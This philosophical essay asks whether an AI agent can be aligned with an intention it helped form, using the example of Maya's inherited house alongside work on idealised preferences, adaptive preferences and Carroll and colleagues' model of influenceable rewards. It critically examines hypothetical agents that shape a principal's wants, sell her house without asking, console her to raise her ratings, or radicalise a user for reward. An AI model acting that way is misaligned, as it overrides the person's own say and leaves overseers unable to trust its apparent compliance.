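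| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were informed and rational | Unknown |

An AI that aims to follow instructions can go wrong by taking them too literally, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Aiming at intentions deals with that problem but doesn't help with Maya's, because she said "sell" and intended it. Her informed preference might be different, or she might not have one. Gabriel himself argued for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than for informed preferences, partly because even a well-informed person can want to harm others.

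An AI that tries to follow its principal's informed preferences also has to decide what to do when the principal says something different. Suppose Maya says "sell" and the agent predicts that an informed Maya would say "let". If the prediction alone gave the agent authority, it could find a tenant against her instructions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised arguments of this type by saying that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. A more sensible version still requires the principal's actual answer, and adds that it must hold up on reflection. An answer that failed this test would give the agent a reason to wait, but not permission to do the opposite.

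The most ambitious proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had done more of our growing up together. The AI would also extrapolate these wishes in the way people would want it to.

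Yudkowsky was writing about humanity's future, but he saw that extrapolating a person's wishes might not give one answer. He used *spread* for the extent to which the extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and *muddle* for the extent to which they contradict each other. He wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and to hold back where they didn't. Fred's wishes have little spread, because he wants the diamond and is only wrong about where it is, but Maya's may have a great deal.

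### The same facts with different effects

Brandt told people to picture the relevant facts vividly, but Velleman objected that the same facts can be vividly presented in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants. Maya could think of the upkeep as £6,000 a year or as about £16 a day. She could also picture a bucket under the leak in her mother's bedroom. All of these are accurate, but she might want to sell after picturing the bucket and not after thinking about £16 a day. Whether her desire to sell meets Brandt's definition would then depend on how she pictured the facts.

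He can't avoid this problem by choosing the presentation that leads to the rational desire, since the procedure is supposed to determine which desire is rational. Making everything as dry as possible wouldn't help either. A spreadsheet is also a presentation, and it suits some considerations, such as the cost of a new boiler, better than others, such as a family Christmas.

This problem is harder to resolve than framing effects in medicine, where a doctor can at least explain that the survival and death rates are equivalent. Brandt's procedure depends on vividness to change what people want. If picturing the bucket makes Maya keener to sell, she can't tell from the procedure alone whether she now appreciates a fact she had known only in the abstract or whether a sad picture is influencing her more than it should.

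Sobel's defence of idealisation contains a reply. He was answering David Enoch, who argued in 2005 that believers in full information have no good reason to idealise. Enoch pointed out that we clean a watch and replace its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time *were* whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if a person's wants are what make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve her wants first. Sobel answers that information directs her wants at the option as it really is, rather than as she imagines it. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the testers cleanse people's palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. People can see the point of these precautions without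 believing that one flavour is objectively best.

This works as a defence of careful tasting because a taster has some reaction to each flavour once the toothpaste is gone. But when the agent varies the order for Maya, she answers "sell" in one order and "let" in the other, and nobody can tell which order distorted her answer.

### Trying out whole lives

Full information about a big decision includes what it would be like to live with each option, and living with an option changes people. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as a life in business or a life in the arts. We come to value some of what our chosen life contains, so she asks how we are to compare the feelings of the different people we would become. Maya might see the house mainly as a source of income after ten years as a landlord, but think of it more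 fondly every year if she sold it.

Sobel supported idealisation in 2009, but in 1994 he had doubted that any one person could take in all the lives open to her. If Maya's advisor lives through them one after another and remembers each, her memories will affect how the later ones feel. She can't find out what it is like to be content in a village and know nothing else if she remembers living in Paris. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she has to get all her memories back at once to compare the lives, and no one knows how a person would react to that.

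Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self would have authority over the actual one. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. That seems right about someone who has always wanted to be less attached to possessions, for example. But it would help Maya only if she had an ideal relevant to the house, and her ideals may be as evenly balanced as her other wants.

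A defender could fairly say that nobody needs to live several lives to decide about a house. Maya could look at the figures, talk to a letting agent and spend a weekend there. This is much more practical, but somebody has to decide which facts she looks at, in what order, and when she has done enough. If the AI agent decides, her reflection is a longer round of its questions. The longer round may well be better, since the first question probably has less influence after two hours than after two minutes. But the sceptic's argument applies unchanged, because the AI still helped to form the intention Maya ends up with.

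### Many possible endpoints

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also writes about the risks of AI, has described a more general form of this problem. He was drawn to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He worries that there are many ways to idealise someone, and that the resulting versions could value very different things.

He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Before reading it, the altruist would call this brainwashing, and afterwards he would say the book had opened his eyes. Should his idealised self read it? Even if that self eventually reads every book, the order might affect which values he ends up with.

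The facts alone don't settle which procedure Maya should use, including whether to decide in a calm mood or an emotional one, or how much weight to give a strong feeling she can't justify. She could go by her own opinions about how to reflect, but she may be undecided about that too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it by the best method. If she does have a firm opinion, it might be mistaken. She could ask which procedure her idealised self would approve of, but that is circular, and such approval is easy to produce. Someone who brainwashed her into loving paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

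Other ways of breaking the tie have similar problems. If all Maya's possible wiser selves voted on what to do with the house, somebody would have to choose the voting rule. If she picked the wiser self she trusted most, the final decision would rest with the Maya who hadn't yet reflected, whose judgement was in doubt.

Carlsmith concludes that a person has to make some choices that create her values rather than just discover them, and that she has to make them throughout reflection, not only at the end. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it.

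This is close to Chang's idea of commitment, and Carlsmith borrows some of her terms. It undermines the hope that reflection could settle the matter without relying on Maya's say-so. If the agent chooses how she reflects, it may have chosen the result. If Maya chooses, it will probably be because the agent asked her how she would like to think about it, and her reply will be another constructed answer.

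### If the procedures agree

A defender of reflective stability doesn't have to find the one correct procedure, though. Some men are clearly bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. Carlsmith makes this point himself, adding that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Similarly, an intention might survive nearly every reasonable way of reflecting, even if nobody can say which way is best.

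Suppose Maya would say "sell" whether she thought about money first, family first or both together, whether she was alone or with her sister, and whether she answered today or in a fortnight. The agent's opening question would then have made no difference to her answer. The agent would still have prompted the intention, but anyone else who asked her sensibly would have got the same answer, so it is hard to see how the agent could be giving itself authority by asking. She would also be fairly unlikely to regret the sale for lack of thought.

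Agreement wouldn't show that Maya had wanted to sell all along. She might have had no view on Monday and still been certain to reach the same view whichever procedure she followed. Agreement also means little if all the procedures share a flaw. If the company behind the agent earned money from sales and wrote every version of the conversation, Maya might say "sell" in all of them. Carlsmith describes a more exotic case in which people who try a bliss-inducing machine regularly come out believing that time in the machine is the best thing in life. Their agreement wouldn't reassure someone deciding whether to get in.

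Partial agreement between procedures can also be useful. Perhaps every reasonable procedure would lead Maya to want the house insured, the leak mended and her mother's letters kept somewhere dry. The agent could do those jobs while she decided the rest.

In the example, Maya gives different answers after different questions. If thinking for longer might settle her on one, the agent should probably let her do so. But suppose careful reflection could take her either way. The strict view can't be right about this case, because it implies that neither answer could authorise anything and that she could never dispose of her own house through an agent. A defender of the view could sensibly concede that her word settles the matter when reflection leaves it open, but that means relying on endorsement alone in exactly the cases the sceptic was asking about.

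### Dinner and the house

Suppose Maya asks the agent at seven o'clock to order her a curry. By nine she won't want one, and if she had thought about her cholesterol she would have asked for soup. The agent still had the right to order the curry, and the restaurant has the right to charge her for it. A want can therefore give full authority even if it doesn't last and wouldn't hold up on reflection.

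A lasting want can also fail to authorise an action. Suppose the agent sells Maya's house without asking her. A year later, she has used the money to pay off her mortgage. She thinks about the sale calmly, with all the facts, and is glad the house is gone. Her want is stable, but largely because of the sale. If the agent had found tenants instead, she might have been just as glad to have kept the house. If her later contentment were enough to authorise the sale, an agent could gain authority by acting first and waiting for her to get used to the result. She might forgive the agent, or even ratify the sale, but the agent had no authority when it sold the house.

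The defender can answer that the test applies before the agent acts, to what Maya would want while both options were still open. That resolves this case but not the case of Beth, the philosopher whose implanted values would survive any amount of reflection.

The stability of Maya's answer still matters to how a careful agent uses its permission. She can put up with the wrong dinner for one evening, but she may never be able to buy the house back. It makes sense for the agent to care more about whether her answer will last when the action can't be undone, even if "sell" and "curry" are equally valid permissions.

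### Owning every change of mind

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that people don't need stable preferences. Many behavioural economists assume that errors of reasoning hide a person's true preferences, and that good policy would give her what she would have chosen without the errors. In 2016 Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticised this view for picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They discussed a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whichever food is displayed more prominently, and imagined a "SuperReasoner" who has ordinary feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. They argued that there is no obvious reason why he shouldn't also want whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front, so liking different things in different settings needn't involve a mistake in reasoning.

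If they are right, Maya's answer might still depend on the order of the questions even if she were smarter and better informed. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden describes a person who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, whether or not they match what she wants now. Her interest lies in having the opportunity to get whatever she turns out to want. If Maya is such a person and says "sell" on Friday and "let" on Sunday, both answers are hers, and she owes nobody an explanation.

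This is an appealingly relaxed way to think about oneself, and it suits the curry well. Sugden was writing about economic policy, especially markets, and not about what entitles an agent to act, but his view supports the idea that Maya's "sell" authorises the agent without having to pass any test of reflection. It also gives the agent a reason to go slowly. If the agent sells on Saturday, Maya may give a different answer on Sunday and regard it as her own, but she won't be able to act on it. Letting the house for six months would keep both possibilities open for longer. That isn't neutral, though, because she would be a landlord for half a year and may come to like it or hate it.

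### Choosing for later selves

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, addresses this last difficulty in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In one of his examples, a woman is deciding between the police and a conservation charity. She expects police work to make her value conformity more. Her values will depend on which job she takes, so she can't just ask which job suits them. Pettigrew treats her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who have to decide together. On his approach, she considers the selves who would exist if she chose a given option, and scores that option by taking a weighted average of how much each of them would value the result.

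In a simplified version with invented numbers, the present Maya rates both options at 5 out of 10. If she sells, her later self will rate having sold at 8. If she lets, her later self will rate having let at 7. Giving equal weight to the present and later selves, selling scores 6.5 and letting scores 6, so she should sell. Maya doesn't need a stable preference, because the method can favour one option even if each later self prefers the option that produced her.

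It does need weights and a common scale, so that an 8 from one self means more satisfaction than a 7 from another. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights. If Maya also counted her younger self, who grew up in the house and would have rated letting at 9 and selling at 2, letting would win easily.

The method is designed for a person making up her own mind. If the agent used it on her behalf, it would have to estimate the ratings and choose the weights, so it would be making much of the decision. It could also raise a score by changing her later self instead of finding a better option. For example, an agent that was good at consoling people could sell the house and spend a month consoling Maya, raising her rating from 6 to 9. Formal models of changing preferences make this danger more precise.

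## Are answers shaped by an AI's questions like adaptive preferences?

An agent that sold Maya's house and then consoled her would be relying on people's tendency to make peace with what has already happened. People also tend to stop wanting what they can't get. Philosophers and economists have argued since the early 1980s about how much these adaptive preferences should count, usually with poverty and oppression in mind. If an AI's questions affect people in a similar way, the sceptic can say that Maya's answer is suspect for the same reason adaptive preferences are. He then no longer needs to claim that an intention an AI helped to form can never give the AI authority.

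### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds that they hang too high, and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which he raised as a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. If everyone's wants adapted without limit, this kind of utilitarianism would give no guidance, since people would be satisfied with any arrangement.

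LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, the change happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. Elster contrasted it with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately brings her wants into line with her situation. A runner whose knees have given out might take up swimming and work at enjoying it, and she can still say that running was wonderful. Elster thought that character planning tends to make people think better of what they can have, whereas unconscious adaptation tends to make them think worse of what they can't.

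Settling for what is available doesn't make a preference adaptive either. Pettigrew's example in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) is a gay man whose religious community abhors his sexuality. If he would rather have a girlfriend and keep his community than have a boyfriend and lose it, he is making a trade-off. His preference is adaptive only if he has come to prefer relationships with women in themselves because relationships with men aren't available to him.

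### Contentment as evidence

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring how well off people are by asking how satisfied they feel. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, since widows were among the most deprived people in India. More likely, they had learned to expect little and not to complain.

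The philosopher Martha Nussbaum shared this concern and wrote about it in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), for a symposium on Sen's work. She often mentions Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them, but Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should judge people's situations by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or get enough to eat. Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that the problem motivates much of Nussbaum's work on these capabilities, but that Nussbaum never says clearly what an adaptive preference is.

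Sen's argument is mainly about evidence. The widows' answers may tell us little about their health, but a doctor would still need their permission to treat them. To cast doubt on Maya's permission, the sceptic has to show that something is wrong with her preference itself.

### Causes that have to stay hidden

Elster thought that adaptive preferences lack autonomy because they form without the person's awareness. In 2011 the philosopher Ben Colburn agreed that they lack autonomy but found this explanation inadequate. Many harmless preferences also have causes that people never notice. A woman may like strong coffee because the smell reminds her of her grandfather's kitchen, without realizing it.

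On Colburn's own explanation, a person is autonomous to the extent that she has decided for herself what to prefer, and *covert influence* undermines this. An influence is covert if she is necessarily unaware of it. The coffee drinker happens to be unaware of her grandfather's influence, but she could learn about it and still enjoy her coffee. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realised he thought so only because they were out of reach. Character planning can be autonomous under Colburn's condition because the runner knows from the start why she is learning to like swimming.

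### Flourishing

Serene Khader, a feminist philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to attribute what is wrong with adaptive preferences to a lack of autonomy. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes a claim that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they can't make decisions about their own lives. She says such claims have become common in stories about women in the global South. They are easy to make about someone who actually has a different problem, such as a girl who makes decisions well but can't finish school because her parents can't pay the fees.

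Khader's 2011 book proposes a different definition, which the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes. It comes to this. A preference is adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. she formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing;
3. we believe she might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

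A standard example is a woman in a very patriarchal society who harms her health by eating less so that her husband and children can have more, even though there is plenty for everyone. She values the sacrifice and will defend it. Khader can explain what is wrong without calling the woman irrational or claiming that an unconscious process shaped her preference.

Khader also warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. A person may be making the best of bad options, in which case her choice shows how she ranks those options but not that she likes them. Or she may have given up one good thing to protect another. Khader's example is a wife who risks catching HIV from her husband rather than refuse him sex, because angering him could endanger her income and physical safety. Some outsiders also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

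The reviewer finds these warnings illuminating but isn't persuaded that autonomy is irrelevant. She thinks Khader argues from the bad effects of calling people nonautonomous to the conclusion that they are autonomous. That seems to be a mistake, since a description can be true even if it is insulting and unhelpful. Khader's warnings are still useful, because they concern how outsiders misjudge other people's wants.

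### When adapting is reasonable

In 2009 Donald Bruckner defended many of the preferences that other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes. Ordinary preferences usually give people some reason to act on them, and he saw no general reason to treat adaptive ones differently. Pettigrew recounts a supporting example from the philosopher David Enoch. A teenager loves both music and philosophy, but music more. She learns that she has little talent for composing and a great deal for philosophy, and she comes to prefer philosophy. It would be strange to tell her to keep pining for a career in music.

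Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones roughly by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He admits that this test needs more work, because not just any reflection will do and requiring full information would be too demanding. The test also has trouble with deep oppression. The woman who goes hungry may approve of her preference, approve of being someone who has it, and so on at every higher level. Enoch treats approval at every level as a possible sign of how deep the oppression is.

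Rosa Terlazzo argued in 2016 that a preference deserves full deference only if the person developed it after exposure to alternatives that were both valuable and live, meaning she could really see herself taking them. Her account doesn't rule out any preference because of its content. A woman who had a real chance of a career and chose to stay at home for her family may be just as autonomous as one who went to work. This approach is more respectful than telling people that they want the wrong things, and it gives outsiders something to fix, the lack of options. It can also treat two people with the same preference differently if only one of them had a real alternative.

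In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) proposes that preferences lack autonomy if injustice shaped them. This condition applies to the hungry woman, whose society violates her rights, but not to the teenager. It is only a sufficient condition, so preferences could also lack autonomy for other reasons.

One of the two objections in Pettigrew's 2024 note uses the example of a gay man in a homophobic society who likes to solve his problems by himself. He can't stop police intimidation or street attacks alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to love working with others and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference by closing off an option, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

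The other objection is that the criterion may be circular. Pettigrew imagines a society that offers women caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Both groups moderately adapt their preferences, and the society then gives everyone what they want. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's view, whether they are adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is oppressive. An AI that shaped its principal's wants and then satisfied them would raise the same difficulty, because her satisfaction couldn't show that the AI had treated her well.

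### How the pressure works

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew also asks why some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support effective consent while others can't.

The essay starts with an example in which you offer a guest an ornament from your shelf and he takes it home. Normally he does nothing wrong. But suppose you always want others to have what they want, because your family punished you as a child whenever you sought something for yourself. You really have this preference, and you endorse it. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong for the guest to take the ornament, though not as wrong as if he had taken it without an offer or threatened you into offering it.

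In another case, you have an illness that will leave you unable to work, and you agree to experimental surgery that might cure you or kill you. Your parents, your lessons, and the novels and films you grew up with all taught you that only a productive life has value. Pettigrew suggests that your consent isn't fully effective and that the surgeon doesn't act well by operating.

Pettigrew finds it natural to think that the problem arises only when strong, unjust social pressure shapes people's preferences, though he leaves open why. The content of these preferences doesn't explain the problem, since altruism can be admirable and people are free to value productivity in their own lives. Outside influence alone doesn't explain it either, because it shapes nearly all preferences. But Pettigrew argues that even strong, unjust social pressure doesn't always spoil consent, and he illustrates this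 with someone called Holt.

Pettigrew considers Holt, who has never wanted children. Society stigmatises and penalises childless people, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt still doesn't want a child but agrees to have one to avoid the penalties. Raising the child then changes how Holt sees parenthood. Holt used to find imaginative play dull and think correcting a child was authoritarian, but now sees play as a way of forming a bond and correction as part of helping the child find out who to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective.

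He compares Holt with M., a character invented by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. M. thinks her daughter-in-law D. is good-hearted but unpolished. She keeps thinking carefully about D. and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. In both cases, sustained attention changes how a person sees someone or something, which in turn changes her preferences.

The ornament and the surgery involve other mechanisms. The altruist's preferences protect her, because someone who really has the wants her family demands won't slip up and be punished. The patient's poor information environment led her to believe that an unproductive life is objectively worthless, and she turned this belief into a preference. Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room and what resources each mechanism leaves for free agency. A threat of severe sanctions leaves little room to decide whether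 to have a preference. A one-sided upbringing may leave room but not the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking. Unjustly forcing Holt into contact with a child leaves more of both, because Holt can still make up their own mind about parenthood. None of these mechanisms removes free agency entirely, as involuntary hypnosis would.

The distinction is plausible, but the mechanisms are hard to separate in practice. In 2011 the psychologists Richard Eibach and Steven Mock found that parents idealised parenthood more after reading only about the costs of raising children than after reading about both the costs and the benefits. This suggests that some parents' enthusiasm is partly a way of coping with what they have given up. Holt might have been paying close attention to the child while also trying to feel better about a decision they couldn't reverse. If so, an observer would struggle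 to tell how much each had contributed.

### Maya's two conversations

Like adaptive pressures, an AI's questions affect which options the principal considers and what she notices about them, often without her realising it. The table compares a typical adaptive preference with Maya's answers in the original example.

| | Typical adaptive preference | Maya's "sell" or "let" |
|---|---|---|
| Options | At least one is out of reach or very costly | Both are open to her |
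| Penalties | Others may punish her for wanting the wrong thing | Nobody threatens her |
| Effect on her life | It may damage her health or prospects | Either answer is compatible with a good life |
| Injustice | Other people often violate her rights | The agent does her no obvious wrong |
| Awareness | She doesn't notice what changed her preference | She doesn't notice the effect of the order |
| Alternatives | She has had little contact with them | She has hardly thought about the other option |

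Elster suggested a quick way to rule out adaptation. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free to do it or not, her desire can't come from necessity. Maya passes this test, since she could have the house sold or let. Elster added that other disreputable mental processes might still have produced the desire, so her answer may be open to other objections.

Colburn's condition gives a less certain result. Maya doesn't know that the order of the questions affected her, but she isn't *necessarily* unaware of it. The agent could tell her, and she might still say "sell", because the bills are real. Director argued that knowing about framing wouldn't change its effect. If that is also true of the order of questions, the influence doesn't depend on being hidden, and Colburn's condition doesn't count against it. That seems too lenient, because an influence that still affects her when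 she knows about it is hardly better than one that stops when she finds out. It may matter more whether she would accept the order of the questions as a reason for selling, and it is hard to imagine that she would.

Pettigrew's essay is most helpful on attention, though it supports the agent less than it might seem to. The question about upkeep gets Maya to attend to something real, but she considered only that one aspect of the house, for perhaps a minute, whereas Holt spent years with an actual child, who could be tiresome one day and delightful the next, and M. thought about D. at length. The agent left Maya free to give any answer, but it gave her few resources for deciding well.

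So neither conversation is a good example of adaptation, though the family conversation could more easily become one. Suppose Maya's relatives sulk for months whenever somebody sells an heirloom. A question about the family's use of the house might remind her of this, and she might come to prefer letting the house because wanting to sell it would mean trouble. The pressure would come from her relatives, but the agent's question would have made her feel it. Nothing in the original example suggests that she has relatives like this.

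### If the agent never mentions letting

The comparison changes if the agent leaves out an option. Suppose it asks only, "Do you want to sell now or wait until spring?" and Maya says "now".

If letting never crossed Maya's mind, she is closer to the surgery patient, who lacked other ways of thinking. She isn't like the fox, because she hasn't turned against anything. Her situation is much less serious than the patient's, and her sister could correct it by mentioning tenants over lunch. Under Terlazzo's account, Maya's "now" already deserves less than full deference, because letting was valuable but was never a live option for her.

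Next, suppose Maya rather liked the idea of letting. The agent keeps offering ways to sell, and she gathers that it can't deal with tenants. She might say, "Fine, sell it. I can't face looking for a letting agent." She still likes the idea of letting but doesn't think it is worth the trouble, which makes her choice a trade-off, like the gay man's decision to keep his community.

But she might instead lose interest in letting over the next few days. She tells herself that tenants wreck carpets and landlords are greedy, and by Thursday she says she would sell even if letting were easy. She has learned nothing new about tenants since Monday, and she doesn't connect her change of mind with the agent's list of options. This is a clear case of sour grapes, and the agent caused it without threatening her or saying anything false.

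The agent could check whether Maya's preference is adaptive by telling her that letting is possible after all. Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse when the missing option came back, so if her interest in letting quickly returned, that would suggest she had adapted. If she read about deposits, spoke to a landlord and still didn't want tenants, her preference would have a better basis, even though it had started as sour grapes. The activist's love of collective work started in a similar way.

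The reason for the omission matters too. Suppose the company behind the agent removed letting from the list because it earns a commission on sales. Maya could reasonably expect an agent working for her to mention such an obvious option. If she was entitled to that, the company wronged her, and Enoch's criterion also counts against her preference. If the agent left letting out because its designers hadn't thought of it, the omission might affect her just as much without being unjust. Elster's account would treat the two cases alike. That seems right if the question is how the preference formed, but the company has much less right to rely on a preference it produced for profit.

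### What to do about a suspect preference

Calling a preference adaptive doesn't settle what other people may do about it. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss such preferences entirely.

Of the philosophers here, Enoch goes furthest towards permitting interference. On his view, a choice that comes from a preference shaped by injustice lacks some of the usual protection against interference. But he calls his political conclusions very tentative, partly because he separates two values that people call autonomy. *Nonalienation* means that a person's own deep commitments determine what happens to her, and *sovereignty* means that she has the last word. Suppose the agent coaxed Maya into answering "sell", then found tenants instead because letting fitted her commitments better. It might be right about her commitments,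 but it would violate her sovereignty by taking the last word away from her.

Khader supports intervention by public institutions, but she wants them to work out its aims with the people it is meant to help. The institutions start with a vague idea of flourishing and make it more specific by talking with those people. She thinks oppressed people fail to want what is good for them only in some respects, so the conversation can build on what they do want. She admits that the difficult cases are those in which people still don't prefer flourishing after the conversation.

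*Adaptive preferences in medicine* makes a related proposal, that we try to understand how a patient's preference came to make sense to her in the world she lives in, rather than judge it in isolation. A doctor who took this advice might ask the surgery patient what work has meant to her before deciding that her upbringing had determined her choice.

In Maya's case, these points favour talking to her again over acting against her answer. If she says "sell" when the agent hasn't mentioned letting the house, the agent should tell her about that option and ask again before it instructs an estate agent. It shouldn't start looking for tenants. Waiting a few days would do her little harm, and if she still says "sell", the decision is hers because she owns the house.

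Another conversation means more questions from the same agent, which is a serious problem when the agent has to help Maya weigh money against family, but much less serious when it has left out an option. The women Khader writes about may need better wages or protection from violence before they have real alternatives, and no conversation can provide those. But Maya's agent can restore the missing option by mentioning it, and if it can't manage a letting itself, it can give her the number of someone who does.

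## Can an AI be aligned with an intention it helped to form?

Maya's agent can mention letting as well as selling, and it can wait a few days before acting. But it still has to open the conversation somehow, and if it can predict her reaction, it can choose her answer by choosing its opening. This is a problem for intent alignment, the view that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants.

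The sceptic can argue as follows. People value intent alignment because it is supposed to constrain an AI. If Maya had wanted for years to keep the house, her wish would be independent of the agent, and an aligned agent would help her keep it even if a sale were less trouble. When she has no view, the agent can succeed just as well by shaping what she wants to suit what it does. The match between her intention and its conduct would then be little evidence that the agent adapts to what she wants.

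Intent alignment concerns motives, so it excludes an agent that asks Maya about upkeep in order to get a sale. That agent is trying to make her want something, rather than trying to do what she wants. But suppose a well-meaning agent knows she will say "sell" after one question and "let" after the other. At this point she wants neither, so its wish to do what she wants gives it no reason to prefer either question. Something else, such as habit or a designer's hunch, has to determine which question it asks, and therefore what happens to the house.

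Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has complained that Christiano's definition makes it hard to distinguish an AI that is wrong about what its user wants from one pursuing something unrelated. Maya's case is worse in one respect, because she has no prior want that the agent could be wrong about.

The problem also grows with the number of principals. Suppose the same agent talks to 100,000 people who have each inherited a house, and it always asks about money first. Many more houses will go on the market than if it had asked about family first, although every owner gets what she asked for. An auditor who compared the owners' instructions with the agent's actions would find nothing wrong.

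### A model of wants that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this worry mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in AI. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, or way of choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score.

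That model has a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩:

- *S* is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
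- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T* gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub> is a reward function for each cognitive state θ in Θ.

The AI's actions can therefore change the person's cognitive state, and a person can score the same event differently in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

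In their main example, an AI can at each step either leave a man named Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the AI then leaves him alone. The table shows how he scores the AI's actions in each state.

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

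Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 and then 100, for a total of 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him the theories earns 100. So an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him to conspiracy theories, even though he hates the idea at the start.

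Most people would probably side with natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe another case with exactly the same numbers. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants it to nudge her every time, including when she is tired. Here people may be inclined to side with energetic Diana, whom the AI has influenced. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, a formula that uses only them can't favour both natural Bob and energetic Diana.

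### Eight ways to score an AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI whose principal's cognitive state may change. The objectives differ mainly in which of her cognitive states is used to score the AI's behavior.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total, with each step scored by her state at that step | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
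| Final reward | The highest total, scored by her state at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The highest total, scored by her state at the start | It can lock in her first views, or leave her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total, scored by the states she would have been in without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those states, and may still influence her badly |
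| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without changing how her states would have developed | Often the AI may do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the next step | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | The highest total, scored by one state that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to pick that state, and the AI may still move her away from it |
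| ParetoUD | A policy that every state she could reach rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one state without costing another | Often only inaction passes |

("UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, the requirement that no reachable state rates the policy below inaction.)

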